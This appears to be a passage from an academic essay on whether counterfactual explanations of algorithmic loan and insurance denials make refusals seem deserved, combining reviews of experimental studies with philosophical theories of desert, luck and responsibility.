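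Farthing objected that most earlier studies had varied the explanation rather than the decision-maker's actual freedom to choose. A letter saying the employer had no choice also gives the applicant more information, so a good reaction could come from either the lack of choice or the added information. Farthing therefore varied harm, freedom and wrongdoing directly, in a workplace simulation with 174 students and a second study using written cases. Harm combined with wrongdoing had the strongest effects on perceived justice and anger. Whether the person responsible could have acted differently had little effect. If the same holds for insurers, a named alternative will do little to change how a denial is judged by someone who thinks insurers should not count night trips.

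There is better evidence that people who accept a rejection as fair also tend to blame themselves. Several studies of hiring found that a good explanation for a rejection can lower applicants' confidence in their own abilities. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that after a fair process, people have little to blame except their own ability or effort. In a field study of layoffs they describe, workers who had belonged to employee involvement programmes, which encourage open communication with management, reacted more favourably to the layoff process than other workers but blamed themselves more, although self-blame was low overall. This may be the blame mechanism in reverse, with people first finding the process fair and then blaming themselves. Even if blame does make refusals easier to accept, it leaves applicants thinking less of themselves.

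### Choices that make no difference

If blame affects how people judge a denial, it matters whether they hold others responsible only for what those others can control. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Choice and personal responsibility*, using choices that gave people no meaningful control.

In one experiment, 422 Norwegian students first spent half an hour making sentences out of scrambled words. A lottery then decided whether each student was paid 800 kroner or nothing. Afterwards, each student acted as a spectator for two others, one lucky and one unlucky, and could move any amount of money from one to the other. Some students had no say in their own lottery. Others first had to choose whether a yellow or a green ball would win, when both were equally likely. A third group chose between the lottery and a guaranteed 25 kroner, a sixteenth of the lottery's average payout.

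Spectators were less likely to split the money equally when the workers had made a choice. When the workers had no choice, 63% of spectators split it equally. This fell to 42% when the workers had picked a colour, and to 47% when they had chosen the lottery over the 25 kroner. On a common philosophical view, neither choice should affect who deserves what, because neither gave anyone a good reason to act differently.

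The researchers then repeated the experiment online, with 5,757 spectators from Norway's general population dividing money between American workers. The stakes were now $8 or nothing, and the certain payment was 25 cents.

| | No choice | Picked a colour | Lottery or 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectators who split the money equally | 78% | 61% | 58% |
| Spectators who gave the loser nothing | 5% | 11% | 17% |
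| Spectators who thought the workers had no control over their earnings | 82.3% | 81.9% | 57.8% |

In another version, the only alternative to the lottery was to lose 25 cents. Spectators still accepted about two and a half times as much inequality as when the workers had no choice.

The spectators don't seem to have been confused. They were no more likely to think workers controlled their earnings when the workers had picked a colour, and the effect was about as large among spectators who said the workers had no control. Spectators who did better on a test of careful thinking were just as susceptible. When the students in the first experiment explained their decisions, 35% of those in the colour group and 42% of those in the 25-kroner group mentioned the workers' choices.

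Every loser in the colour game could truthfully have been told that they would have won with the other colour. This counterfactual explanation would have been useless as advice and no basis for blame, yet the fact behind it made some spectators less willing to share. Sarah's position is a little like this if she didn't know that her insurer counted night trips. However, most spectators in the online experiment still split the money equally, and in both experiments picking a colour changed the behaviour of only about one in five or six of them.

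Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that both Americans and Norwegians accept far more inequality when it comes from merit than when it comes from luck. But some people need little reason to treat an outcome that came from luck as one the person chose.

### Effort under bad circumstances

Applicants' choices are usually more meaningful than picking a colour, but circumstances shape them. Someone may save little because their rent is high. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) asked whether Americans take such circumstances into account when they judge what others deserve.

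Andre hired people online to collect email addresses for either 50 cents or 10 cents apiece, decided by lottery. Those who knew they would get 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those who knew they would get 10 cents completed 5.0. Then 653 American adults decided how to divide the earnings of one high-paid and one low-paid worker for seven combinations of effort. Half of these adults heard that the workers had learned their rates only after finishing, so both had worked under the same expectations. The other half heard that the workers had known their rates from the start, so the low rate had discouraged one of them.

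The spectators corrected for the unequal pay by raising the low-paid worker's average share of the money from 31.9% to about 44%. But they did not correct for discouragement. The low-paid worker got 44.1% when neither worker had known the rates and 43.6% when both had. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points in the low-paid worker's share when both knew the rates.

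The spectators knew that pay affects effort, and even slightly overestimated how much. Reminding them of it just before they decided made no difference. But they did respond to certainty about how an individual worker would have behaved. In a further study with 945 people, Andre had asked workers in advance how many tasks they would do at each rate. Some spectators learned that the low-paid worker would have matched the other worker's effort at the higher rate of 50 cents. They gave this worker 9.7 percentage points more than spectators who learned that the higher rate would have changed nothing. Spectators who weren't told either way treated the worker much as if the higher rate would have changed nothing.

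Even with this knowledge, many people based rewards on what the workers had actually done. One participant wrote, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Andre estimates that 40% of Americans reward actual effort whatever the circumstances, while 28% would reward the effort each person would have made in equal circumstances. Most of the rest either leave the earnings as they are or split them equally.

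Andre also described more realistic cases, including a black employee who doesn't work hard for a promotion because a racist boss would never grant it. Most respondents (81%) thought the circumstances were unfair, but 96% thought the unequal outcome was fair.

Lenders use a different kind of counterfactual in their letters. They describe what the decision would have been if the applicant had saved more. The equivalent here of what Andre's spectators needed to know is how much the applicant would have saved if the rent had been lower, and a lender can't work that out from its model. So a reader of the letter learns what the applicant did that counted against them, but nothing about the circumstances behind it. If people judge applicants as the spectators judged workers, most will not fill in that missing information themselves.

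In both sets of experiments, onlookers divided money between strangers who had done similar work. No lender had to predict whether someone would repay, and participants didn't judge their own bad luck. The results show how readily onlookers assign responsibility, but applicants know more about their own circumstances and may be harder to persuade.

### Relevance counts for more than choice

People also judge whether a system should use a particular kind of information at all. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) studied this with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They told 576 Americans that judges in Florida used the program to help decide who could go free on bail, and asked whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information. Participants also rated each kind for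 eight properties, such as relevance, reliability and privacy. Another property, which the researchers call volitionality, was whether "a person can change" the information "by making a choice or decision".

In the smaller of the two samples, 95% of respondents thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% thought the same of the defendant's own criminal record. Far fewer thought it fair to use the criminal records of family and friends (26%) or education and behaviour at school (21%).

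Across both samples, people were more likely to think a feature fair if they thought a person could change it. Each extra point for changeability on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds by 1.18. Each extra point for relevance multiplied them by 2.47, about the same effect as five and a half points for changeability. School behaviour was rated the least fair feature, even though pupils have some control over it.

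This seems to clash with the colour game, where a meaningless choice had a large effect. One possible reason is that spectators in the game had little other information, whereas respondents in the bail survey could consider whether a fact was relevant to the decision. The questions also differed, and it can be fair to consider something a person never chose. The odds come from comparing people's answers within a survey, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed a participant's mind about whether a feature was under a person's control.

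For lenders, the survey suggests that naming a change within the applicant's power won't do much good unless the change also seems relevant to the decision. The car-loan applicants who read that they should telework more, for example, probably found that advice irrelevant. Participants in the bail survey also disagreed widely about how voluntary each of the ten features was, so a lender can't assume that applicants will see income or savings as something they chose.

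### Mistaking a pattern for a cause

Counterfactual explanations may change what people consider relevant. "If you had earned more, you would have been approved" describes only the lender's model, but people often use such sentences to talk about causes. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people would mistake statements about a model for statements about real-world causes.

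In one experiment, 93 people were asked to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine facts about him without hearing about any AI system. Another heard that an AI system had used these facts to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group heard this too and got a counterfactual explanation for each fact. Some facts, such as whether Tom had an advanced degree, might affect his pay. Some, such as whether he rented a penthouse, were more likely to be results of high pay, and others had no obvious connection with it. According to one explanation, the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

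Participants rated how strongly they expected people with office plants to earn more, and whether Tom should get one in the hope of a raise. Compared with knowing only the prediction, seeing the explanations did not significantly change what people expected, but it made them more willing to recommend the change. So they became more inclined to treat a plant as a way to get higher pay, even though they didn't see it as a better sign of high pay. The effect held for most of the facts, but not for the degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people already thought were good ways to earn more.

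In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note to some versions explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors they use may not cause higher salaries. With the note, people who read the explanations were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction.

The researchers invented the explanations, so no real model had a rule about office plants, and Tom was seeking advice, not appealing against a refusal. But a similar mistake could easily affect how people judge a denial. Sarah might read that fewer night trips would have got her the cheapest price and conclude that night driving makes her dangerous. That may be true, or drivers who go out at night may have more accidents for some other reason. Either way, the explanation would give her more confidence in the insurer's rule than she has grounds for. This would be an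 effect of information, though partly of misinformation. It would also make her seem more to blame, because a person who has done something risky seems more at fault than one who merely belongs to a higher-risk group.

### What could separate the mechanisms

The loan experiments best support the explanation based on information. Participants in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues were onlookers with no loan to apply for, so control is unlikely to explain why named alternatives made them feel better informed. But the study mostly measured how informed people felt, so it could hardly have detected an effect of blame.

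Comparing the five letters can't separate the mechanisms, because advice to borrow 10% less informs applicants, gives them a next step and implies that they asked for too much. None of these studies asked participants whose fault the refusal was. Binns and colleagues came closest to testing blame, by asking whether the outcome was deserved, but in their experiments the style of explanation had little effect on the answers.

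A better experiment would keep the letter the same and change the applicant's situation. Every letter could say that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 10% less, and that they may apply again. To buy the house with a smaller loan, the applicant would need savings to cover the difference. The story could vary whether they had those savings when they applied and whether they have them now. In some versions the applicant would have spent the savings on an urgent repair since applying, and in others a relative would have just given them the money.

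| Savings when applying | Savings now | If control matters | If blame matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | letter helps | letter helps |
| Yes | No | no effect | letter helps |
| No | Yes | letter helps | no effect |
| No | No | no effect | no effect |

If only information matters, the letter should help equally in all four situations. Having money in the bank might make any refusal easier to bear, so the letter's effect should be measured in each situation against a comparison group that gets only a bare reason, such as "loan too large for your income". People with no savings at either time provide the clearest test of information, because they couldn't have acted on the advice then and can't now.

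Participants would rate how fair the decision was and how much the applicant deserved it. They would also say how well informed they felt, whose fault the refusal was, and how likely the applicant was to succeed next time. Half could read the story as the applicant and half as an onlooker. Giving some participants the note about correlation would show whether a mistaken belief about causes contributes to the effect.

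The study would have to be large. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point and having savings now makes the letter 0.3 points more effective, an experiment would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting this, before splitting them into applicants and onlookers. Participants would also still be imagining a refusal. Researchers could get closer to a real refusal by using real earnings, as Andre did and as Cappelen and colleagues did. Participants might make a real choice and then apply for a well-paid online task, with some getting a real second chance.

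## When does control over one's circumstances make an outcome deserved?

Onlookers sometimes blame people for outcomes they could hardly influence, so a letter can make an applicant look responsible for a refusal they did not deserve. The lender in the earlier example doubles an applicant's income, adds their savings, and approves scores of 100 or more. Ruth and Daniel each have an income of 40 and savings of 10, in thousands of dollars, so both score 90. The lender refuses them and tells each that another 10 in savings would have led to approval.

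Ruth has had her job for years and could have put aside 10 over the past year, but she spent it on travel. Daniel lost his job when a factory closed and didn't find his current one until last month, so he had no wage to save from in between. The lender doesn't know any of this because its model uses only income and savings.

### The parts of a desert claim

Most later philosophers start from the analysis in Feinberg's *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970). A claim about desert has the form "person *S* deserves treatment *X* because of *F*", where *F* is the desert base. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a student deserves a high grade because of a good paper, and the victim of an industrial accident deserves compensation from a negligent employer. "Ruth deserves the refusal" is therefore incomplete without a base. The base might be that she has only 10 in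 savings, that she may not repay, or that she spent money on travel, and only the last is something she did.

Desert also differs from entitlement, which comes from the rules of an institution. The encyclopedia gives the example of a grandfather who leaves everything to a rich grandchild who treated him badly, and nothing to a poor one who was kind. The law entitles the first grandchild to the money, but the second deserves it more. Similarly, if the lender has promised a loan to anyone who scores 100, people with that score are entitled to one, however they got their savings. The letter establishes that Ruth and Daniel are not entitled to a loan, but it doesn't settle what they deserve.

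Philosophers have proposed three limits on what can count as a desert base:

- The base must be a fact about the person (the Aboutness Principle).
- The person must be responsible for it (the Responsibility Principle).
- The person must already have it when they begin to deserve the treatment (the Temporality Principle).

Under the Responsibility Principle, Daniel would not deserve the outcome, because he didn't close the factory. But the principle has counterexamples. Diners who fall ill from spoiled food deserve compensation, and a sick child deserves care, though none of them is responsible for being ill. In these cases the person deserves something good, but it is harder to think of a punishment that someone deserves for something outside their control.

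It is less clear whether students must have control over their grades to deserve them. A student with little talent may work hard, write a poor paper and still deserve a low mark. Control matters a great deal if refusing a loan is like punishing someone, but it may hardly matter if refusing a loan is more like marking a paper, because a mark is only supposed to reflect the quality of the work.

### Nobody deserves their starting place

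Even Ruth's choice to travel may reflect her upbringing, if she grew up in a family that never had to save. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, argued that nobody deserves their natural abilities "nor merits a more favorable starting place in society". People do nothing to earn their parents, schooling or talents, yet these affect what they later achieve. Rawls thought they also affect how hard people try. If so, we can't dismiss someone's complaint about being poor just because they would have done better with more effort.

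Rawls thought that people with natural advantages should be allowed to gain from them, but only on terms that also improve the position of those who have lost out.

Robert Nozick objected that this argument credits everything notable about a person to outside causes, which is awkward for a theory that gives so much weight to people's choices. He also denied that people have to deserve whatever makes them deserving. A violinist may deserve applause for playing well even though she did nothing to earn her musical ear.

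Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, thought that the argument, read this way, would prove too much. Suppose a society without large inequalities offers a bonus for overtime, and some people take it while others prefer the free time. Something in their backgrounds that they didn't earn will explain why they chose differently. If unearned causes were enough to discredit a choice, no choice could ever justify a difference in pay.

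I think Nozick and Scanlon are right that a choice is still a choice even if something caused it. But neither objection refutes Rawls's point about where people start. Ruth may be responsible for how she used her wages without deserving to have had them when Daniel had none.

### Luck, choice and the habit of saving

Several philosophers since Rawls, known as luck egalitarians, have tried to separate the part of a person's situation that comes from luck from the part that comes from choice. Ronald Dworkin drew their main distinction in 1981, between option luck, which is a matter of "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", and brute luck, which covers risks that people did not choose to run. If Ruth had lost money in shares, that would have been bad option luck. The factory closure was bad brute luck for Daniel. On Dworkin's view, justice requires compensation for bad brute luck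 but not for bad option luck, provided people started with equal resources.

Ruth's travel was not a gamble, because she knew what she was buying. Dworkin also accepts the effects of such choices. He would allow inequalities that arise because people "choose to invest rather than consume", in words quoted by a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), but not those due to differences in talent.

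Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, explains that for Dworkin, brute luck becomes option luck when everyone can buy insurance against it on equal and affordable terms. If Daniel could have insured his wages and didn't, his year without savings begins to look like the result of a choice. Whether he controlled his circumstances then depends on what insurance was available.

Dworkin holds people responsible for their tastes and expects them to live within their means. In 1989, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson each objected that genes and upbringing shape many tastes, which can be very hard to change. Suppose Ruth's parents were always in debt, and she learned as a child that money disappears unless you spend it. Dworkin would hold her responsible for her dislike of saving, while Cohen and Arneson would ask whether she could have avoided acquiring it.

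Arneson wanted all young adults to have options that offer equal prospects of welfare. Later differences due to their own choices would then be fair. But choosing well takes foresight, perseverance and self-confidence, which people owe partly to their genes and parents. He therefore thought it was sometimes unfair to hold people fully responsible for how well they choose.

None of this implies that Ruth deserves to be refused a loan. *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* contrasts theories that distribute goods according to responsibility with older theories that give people what they deserve. A luck egalitarian can hold that nobody owes Ruth compensation for the money she spent on a trip abroad without also holding that she deserves to go without a loan because of it.

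### Comparing applicants with their own group

If circumstances affect how much effort people make, a theory that rewards effort needs a way to allow for this. The economist John Roemer proposed one in 1993, in *A Pragmatic Theory of Responsibility for the Egalitarian Planner*. Society first agrees on a list of circumstances that people can't control, such as their parents' occupation. It then sorts people into groups that share those circumstances and ranks each person within their group. Roemer treats people with the same rank as having exercised responsibility to the same degree, even if they achieved very different results.

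Suppose Ruth comes from a group with median savings of 20, and Daniel from one with a median of 5. The lender treats their savings of 10 alike. Roemer would see that Ruth has half the median for her group, while Daniel has twice the median for his. To compare their ranks exactly, we need to know more about how savings vary in each group:

| | A quarter have saved less than | Half have saved less than | Three-quarters have saved less than |
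|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's group | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Daniel's group | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Ruth's savings are higher than those of a quarter of her group, and Daniel's are higher than those of three-quarters of his. Someone with Daniel's rank in Ruth's group would have saved 30. If the lender credited each applicant with the savings of someone at the same rank in Ruth's group, Ruth would still score 80 + 10 = 90, but Daniel would score 80 + 30 = 110 and get the loan.

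This treats the whole difference between the groups as circumstance and every difference within a group as the person's own doing, and either assumption could be wrong. Daniel might owe his rank to a gift from an aunt, and Ruth might owe hers to a year of paying for her mother's care. A longer list of circumstances would catch more cases like these, but it would also make the groups smaller, until each person was in a group of one with nobody to compare them with. Roemer leaves each society to decide where the list should stop.

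Effort may also be hard to separate from talent, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* raises for theories of this kind. People who are good with money probably find saving more rewarding, so some of what looks like effort may be talent.

The proposal also doesn't show that the lender should approve Daniel. His real savings of 10 would cover the same number of missed payments as Ruth's, whatever his rank. Roemer was writing for a planner who distributes public resources. That planner could guarantee Daniel's loan or top up his savings, which would compensate him for his start in life without requiring the lender to treat him as if he had another 20 saved. So if Daniel has a claim, it seems to be mainly on society.

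### A fair chance to avoid the outcome

Scanlon considers the question without ranking anyone's effort. He imagines town officials who have to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. Some chemicals will escape and may damage the lungs of especially sensitive people. The officials put up fences and signs, wet the waste down, cover the trucks, and warn everyone to stay indoors, but a few people are still hurt.

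One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk, while a woman hears them but climbs the fence out of curiosity to watch. Most people would say she has only herself to blame. Scanlon calls the idea behind this reaction the Forfeiture View, which holds that someone who knowingly passes up the chance to avoid a harm can't complain of suffering it.

Scanlon rejects this view as an account of what makes a policy fair. He thinks choice matters because people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on decisions they make under decent conditions. The officials owe people that opportunity, along with other reasonable protection. Once they have provided both, the woman has no claim against them. Her decision to climb the fence matters mainly because it shows that she had the opportunity.

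He supports this with the example of another man, who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, but he has no more claim against the town than the woman who climbed the fence. Conversely, people can choose voluntarily from options so poor that nobody has done enough for them.

Scanlon also separates this from desert. Another woman in his example knows the danger and works outdoors anyway, because she cares deeply about a project and may not have long to finish it. Her decision may be sensible. She can't complain about the damage to her lungs, but it would be strange to say she deserved it.

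For lenders, this moves attention from the applicant's choice to the conditions in which they made it. The officials put up their signs before the trucks arrived, whereas a lender that keeps its criteria secret tells applicants what would have worked only after denying them. Ruth had some warning because she could reasonably have guessed that savings help, but Sarah had much less reason to guess that her insurer counted night trips.

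How much is enough remains open. Scanlon admits that Rawls and Nozick would disagree about it, but he thinks they would do better to argue about what people owe one another than about what caused people's choices. Scanlon usually judges an opportunity by its value to people with normal foresight and self-control, but *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues that we should ask how well placed the particular person is to use it, given how they tend to choose. If Ruth really finds it unusually hard to save, the same opportunity was worth less to her.

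*Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) examines whether Scanlon's account can explain both why having an opportunity is valuable and why that value should make it acceptable to leave someone with the result of misusing it. Scanlon's answer in the lectures is partly about cost. Most people look after their own safety more actively than others would, and few want to pay for strangers to supervise them. This is a good reason to limit what the officials must do, but it isn't a reason to think that the injured deserve their injuries.

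### Avoidable and still unjust

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians give too much weight to whether someone could have avoided a bad result. She describes an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On the strictest version of the theory, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, the driver has no claim of justice to medical care, so doctors could switch off his respirator once a court had found him at fault. If he survives but goes blind, the post office could turn away his guide dog while admitting the dogs of people born blind.

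Some of Anderson's examples involve people who chose well. Firefighters and miners choose dangerous work, and parents who stay at home to care for their children choose to go without a wage. Another person has such a run of bad luck that she can't afford both insurance and food, so she drops the insurance to feed her family. When the next disaster comes, someone could truthfully tell her that she could have kept it. Anderson thinks that buying the food was both rational and morally required.

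The political theorist Amy Gutmann suggested two replies. Luck egalitarians could say that some results are so awful that nobody deserves them, however careless they have been. They could also support compulsory insurance to protect people from their own mistakes, as seat belt laws do. Anderson accepts the spirit of both replies but thinks they lead away from luck egalitarianism. The first implies that society should guarantee everyone certain goods, such as medical care, whatever they have done. In response to the second, she argues that having to wear a seat belt is a trivial imposition, but that citizens deserve a better reason for losing a serious freedom than the state's claim to know their interests best.

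Arneson responded in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000). He was willing to replace strict equality with the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are, and less the more responsible they are for their situation. On this view, the injured driver's fault counts against him, but his need can easily outweigh it. This avoids the harshest results, but only by treating avoidability as one consideration among several.

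Anderson's own theory, which she calls democratic equality, guarantees people what they need to live as free and equal citizens and leaves them responsible for other goods. It probably wouldn't oblige anyone to lend Ruth money for another trip. A refusal would matter more under this theory if it left an applicant without housing or open to exploitation, whether or not they could have saved more.

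### Having to prove a lack of control

Anyone applying a theory that excuses people for what they couldn't control has to find out what they could control. Jonathan Wolff objected to this in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998). Suppose a man can claim unemployment support only if he isn't unemployed by choice. When jobs are plentiful, he has to convince an official that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants him. He also has to admit this to himself. Wolff calls this shameful revelation, and thinks it gives even an egalitarian society a reason to pay some benefits unconditionally.

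Anderson also objects to the reasons for helping. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends compensation to the untalented with a letter explaining that their abilities are too meagre for the market. She thinks that even if the letter were kept secret, the policy would still rest on pity.

An applicant who wants to show that they could not have taken the lender's alternative faces a small version of Wolff's problem. The more fairly a lender tries to judge control, the more personal information it has to ask for. Daniel would have to describe his year without work. Someone else might have to explain that their manager laughed when they asked for a raise, or that their partner controls the bank account.

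In *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?*, Firth (2013) replied to Wolff that people in an ideal egalitarian society wouldn't judge one another by their marketable talents, so admitting to having few wouldn't be shameful. Fairness and respect might then be compatible. This is a fair answer to an objection about ideal societies, but it applies less well to Daniel, who lives in a society where many people do look down on the unemployed.

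A lender could also ask for less information by letting applicants rule out a change without saying why, which the research on individual preferences showed is possible. This works well for finding a better recommendation, since few people would lie to get advice that suits them less. It wouldn't work for deciding who deserves compensation, because everyone would then have a reason to rule changes out.

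### Does responsibility need an alternative at all?

The arguments so far depend on the premise that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt challenged this premise in his 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and can control Jones's decisions, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

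Critics such as David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then something has already determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Defenders of Frankfurt have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether they succeed.

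Sarah could be in Jones's position. Suppose she drives at night because she likes empty roads, and her employer would have put her on night shifts if she hadn't already been driving at night so often. She couldn't have kept her night driving below 10%, but she still chose to make those trips.

Ruth's case is different because the lender refused her for something she lacked. Suppose a creditor had a court order on her account and would have taken any money she paid in. She didn't know this and spent her money on travel for her own reasons. Peter van Inwagen described a similar case in 1978. A man sees a crime from his window and decides not to call the police, unaware that his phone is dead. He may be to blame for not trying, but it is hard to hold him responsible for failing to reach the police, since he couldn't have. By the same reasoning, Ruth might be responsible for not trying to save,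 but not for having no more than 10 in the bank.

Many of the alternatives named in a denial are things the applicant failed to have or do, such as having more savings or a longer job history. If the applicant could not really have had or done them, that still seems to be a good excuse, whatever we think of Jones.

Scanlon's account suggests why intuitions differ here. Blaming someone means criticising how they governed their own conduct, and for that it is enough that they could reflect on their reasons and act on them. The options people had are central instead to deciding who should bear a burden. An applicant might therefore be open to criticism even without an alternative. An applicant might also do nothing wrong by passing up an excellent alternative, as when the conduct at issue is night driving or travel, which are not moral faults.

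### From "you could have got the loan" to "you deserved the refusal"

Someone who reads Ruth's letter and concludes that she deserved the refusal is relying on at least five premises:

1. The alternative was open to her before the decision.
2. She could have known of it.
3. Its cost was reasonable.
4. She was responsible for not taking it.
5. The lender's criterion was proper.

The letter doesn't establish any of them. It reports only that the model's output would have been different if the savings figure had been 20.

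An applicant's control depends partly on whether the alternative was open before the decision. Some alternatives take a long time to carry out. At 1 a month, saving another 10 takes ten months, so the applicant must have had money to spare since well before applying. Ruth did, but Daniel didn't. The methods for finding alternatives check which changes are possible from the applicant's present position, so even a carefully chosen recommendation doesn't show what was possible last year.

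**Possible to know.** In *Responsibility and the value of choice*, Scanlon notes that a choice can do less to make its result legitimate when the person had false beliefs or lacked information. The applicant need not have known the lender's criteria, since the man who forgot the warning about the waste had no complaint. It seems enough that the lender made its criteria easy to find, or that most people would expect them. But an applicant may know a criterion only in part. Ruth knew that savings help, but she may have believed that 10 was plenty, and a lender that never published its threshold gave her no reason to think otherwise.

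**Reasonable sacrifice.** Ruth would have had to give up a trip, while Anderson's mother would have had to let her family go hungry. Both alternatives were physically possible, and a model can't distinguish between them. Whether a sacrifice is reasonable also depends on what the person would have gained from it. Skipping a holiday may be sensible to qualify for a mortgage, but not to qualify for a holiday loan.

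An applicant has a familiar excuse for not saving if a partner takes their wages or they are too ill to manage their money. Arneson's worry about foresight and perseverance is harder to deal with, because most failures to save involve some lack of both. If that lack always excused people, nobody would be responsible for acting unwisely. More plausibly, it reduces responsibility by degrees, and more for someone who grew up in chaos than for someone who just prefers travelling.

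**A proper criterion.** Suppose a lender refuses everyone who wears a headscarf and says so on its website. An applicant knows the rule and could take off her scarf in a second, but decides not to. If wearing it matters little to her, she would also give up little by removing it. All the earlier premises could hold, and the refusal would still be undeserved, because the lender had no business imposing the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desert uses slavery to show that an institution's rules can assign people burdens they do nothing to deserve. A criterion must at least have a real bearing on the decision. Having savings probably meets this test for a loan, but being named Jared fails it for a job, even if a hiring tool favors the name.

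Even if all five premises hold for Ruth, it doesn't quite follow that she deserved the refusal. Perhaps she travelled to spend time with a dying friend, knowing that she might be refused the loan as a result, and would do the same again. Like the woman with her outdoor project, she has no complaint against the lender, but the refusal is not a fitting response to what she did. To conclude that she deserved it, one would need a sixth premise, that spending the money was conduct that merits going without credit. This premise is rarely stated, and it isn't very plausible.

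Daniel's case shows most clearly why an alternative for the future can't settle the matter:

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 40 and 10 | 40 and 10 |
| Change that would lead to approval | 10 more in savings | 10 more in savings |
| Can save 10 over the coming year | yes | yes |
| Could have saved 10 over the past year | yes | no |

The first three rows are the same for Ruth and Daniel, so a lender that looks only at these has to treat them alike. If being able to qualify next year showed that an applicant deserved to be refused this year, Daniel would deserve his refusal as much as Ruth deserves hers. But he had no wage to save from. Under the Temporality Principle, the inference fails because Daniel's ability to save began last month and can't make him deserve anything for what he did before then. If he now earns steadily for a year and saves nothing, that may count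 against him when he applies again, but it won't change what he deserved the first time.

### A refusal as a forecast

The lender could answer that it is predicting whether it will get its money back, not judging what anyone deserves. Suppose a loan earns it $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $5,000 if the borrower defaults, so that it breaks even when one borrower in six defaults. If one in five people with Ruth and Daniel's score would default, the lender earns $4,000 and loses $5,000 on every five loans. It refuses them all for that reason, whether they spent their money on travel, on medicine or not at all.

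On this view the five premises are irrelevant. The lender isn't blaming Ruth, so it doesn't need her to have had an alternative. It could give the same defense for a refusal based on something she can't change, if the law allows it to use that information. Naming an alternative therefore does nothing to justify the refusal, though it may still be useful advice.

The forecast would also make a poor desert base. Four out of five of the people refused would have repaid. The fifth would have defaulted, but most philosophers are reluctant to say that people deserve to suffer for something they haven't done yet. The encyclopedia discusses this as "pre-punishment". The lender also can't tell which of the five would default, which weakens the possible reply that this person already has the property of being a future defaulter.

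Feinberg's account offers another reason to distinguish forecasts from desert. He thought the basic things people deserve are attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve grades, prizes and penalties as expressions of those attitudes. An applicant couldn't deserve a refusal in this way if it expresses no disapproval. Such a refusal differs from a punishment, and also from a grade, which evaluates work the student has already done.

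Lending can also involve desert. Someone who has repaid every debt for twenty years has earned some trust, and might reasonably say that they deserve to have their record count. This is why the word "creditworthy" has a moral connotation. An accurate forecast also doesn't answer Rawls or Roemer, who would object to a society in which Daniel's background left him with so little to show a lender.

The forecast defence is honest as long as the lender keeps to a forecast, such as "Applicants with your savings default too often for us to lend to them", which makes no claim about Ruth's or Daniel's conduct. A lender that writes "You would have got the loan if you had been more careful with your money" is making a claim about the applicant's conduct, and has to defend all five premises about a person whose past it knows almost nothing about.

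## What good does recourse do the person denied?

Daniel can save 10 over the coming year and apply again. This recourse may be worth a great deal to him, even though it can't make the first refusal deserved. One main account of its value is about planning, and the other is about freedom. Both assume that the advice works, which researchers have only recently begun to test.

### Plans that hang on a decision

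A refused loan can affect much more than one purchase. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. They also cite a study of New Jersey drivers with suspended licences, a penalty often unrelated to safe driving. Of those drivers, 42% said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of that group said they could not find another.

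Their case for recourse can be set out in four steps:

1. A good life includes making and carrying out plans that take years.
2. Such plans often depend on decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, some of which will be unfavourable.
3. People can plan sensibly after an unfavourable decision only if they know what would get them a better one.
4. So people need a dependable way to reverse unfavourable decisions, and they need to know that they have it.

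Recourse must be dependable because Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat it as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, one that delivers its benefit in many possible situations and not just the actual one. A friend, for example, is good to you now and would still be good to you if you lost your money. Similarly, people have recourse in this sense only if they could put things right after many different setbacks. A Kantian version of the argument grounds human dignity in people's capacity to choose goals and direct their own lives, both of which take long-term planning.

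The third step is too strong, because people can also plan around a final refusal. Someone who knows they will never get the car loan can look for a job on a bus route. The argument therefore supports predictable rules at least as strongly as reversible decisions. Reversing a decision matters most when the person has no tolerable alternative, as when the loan is for somewhere to live.

The conclusion also requires more than a typical letter provides. Suppose the lender tells Daniel only that he needs another 10 in savings, but his rent goes up and he saves just 6. He would still qualify if his income rose from 40 to 42, because 84 + 16 = 100, but he doesn't know that. The letter gave him one route to approval, and he would need to know the rule to find another.

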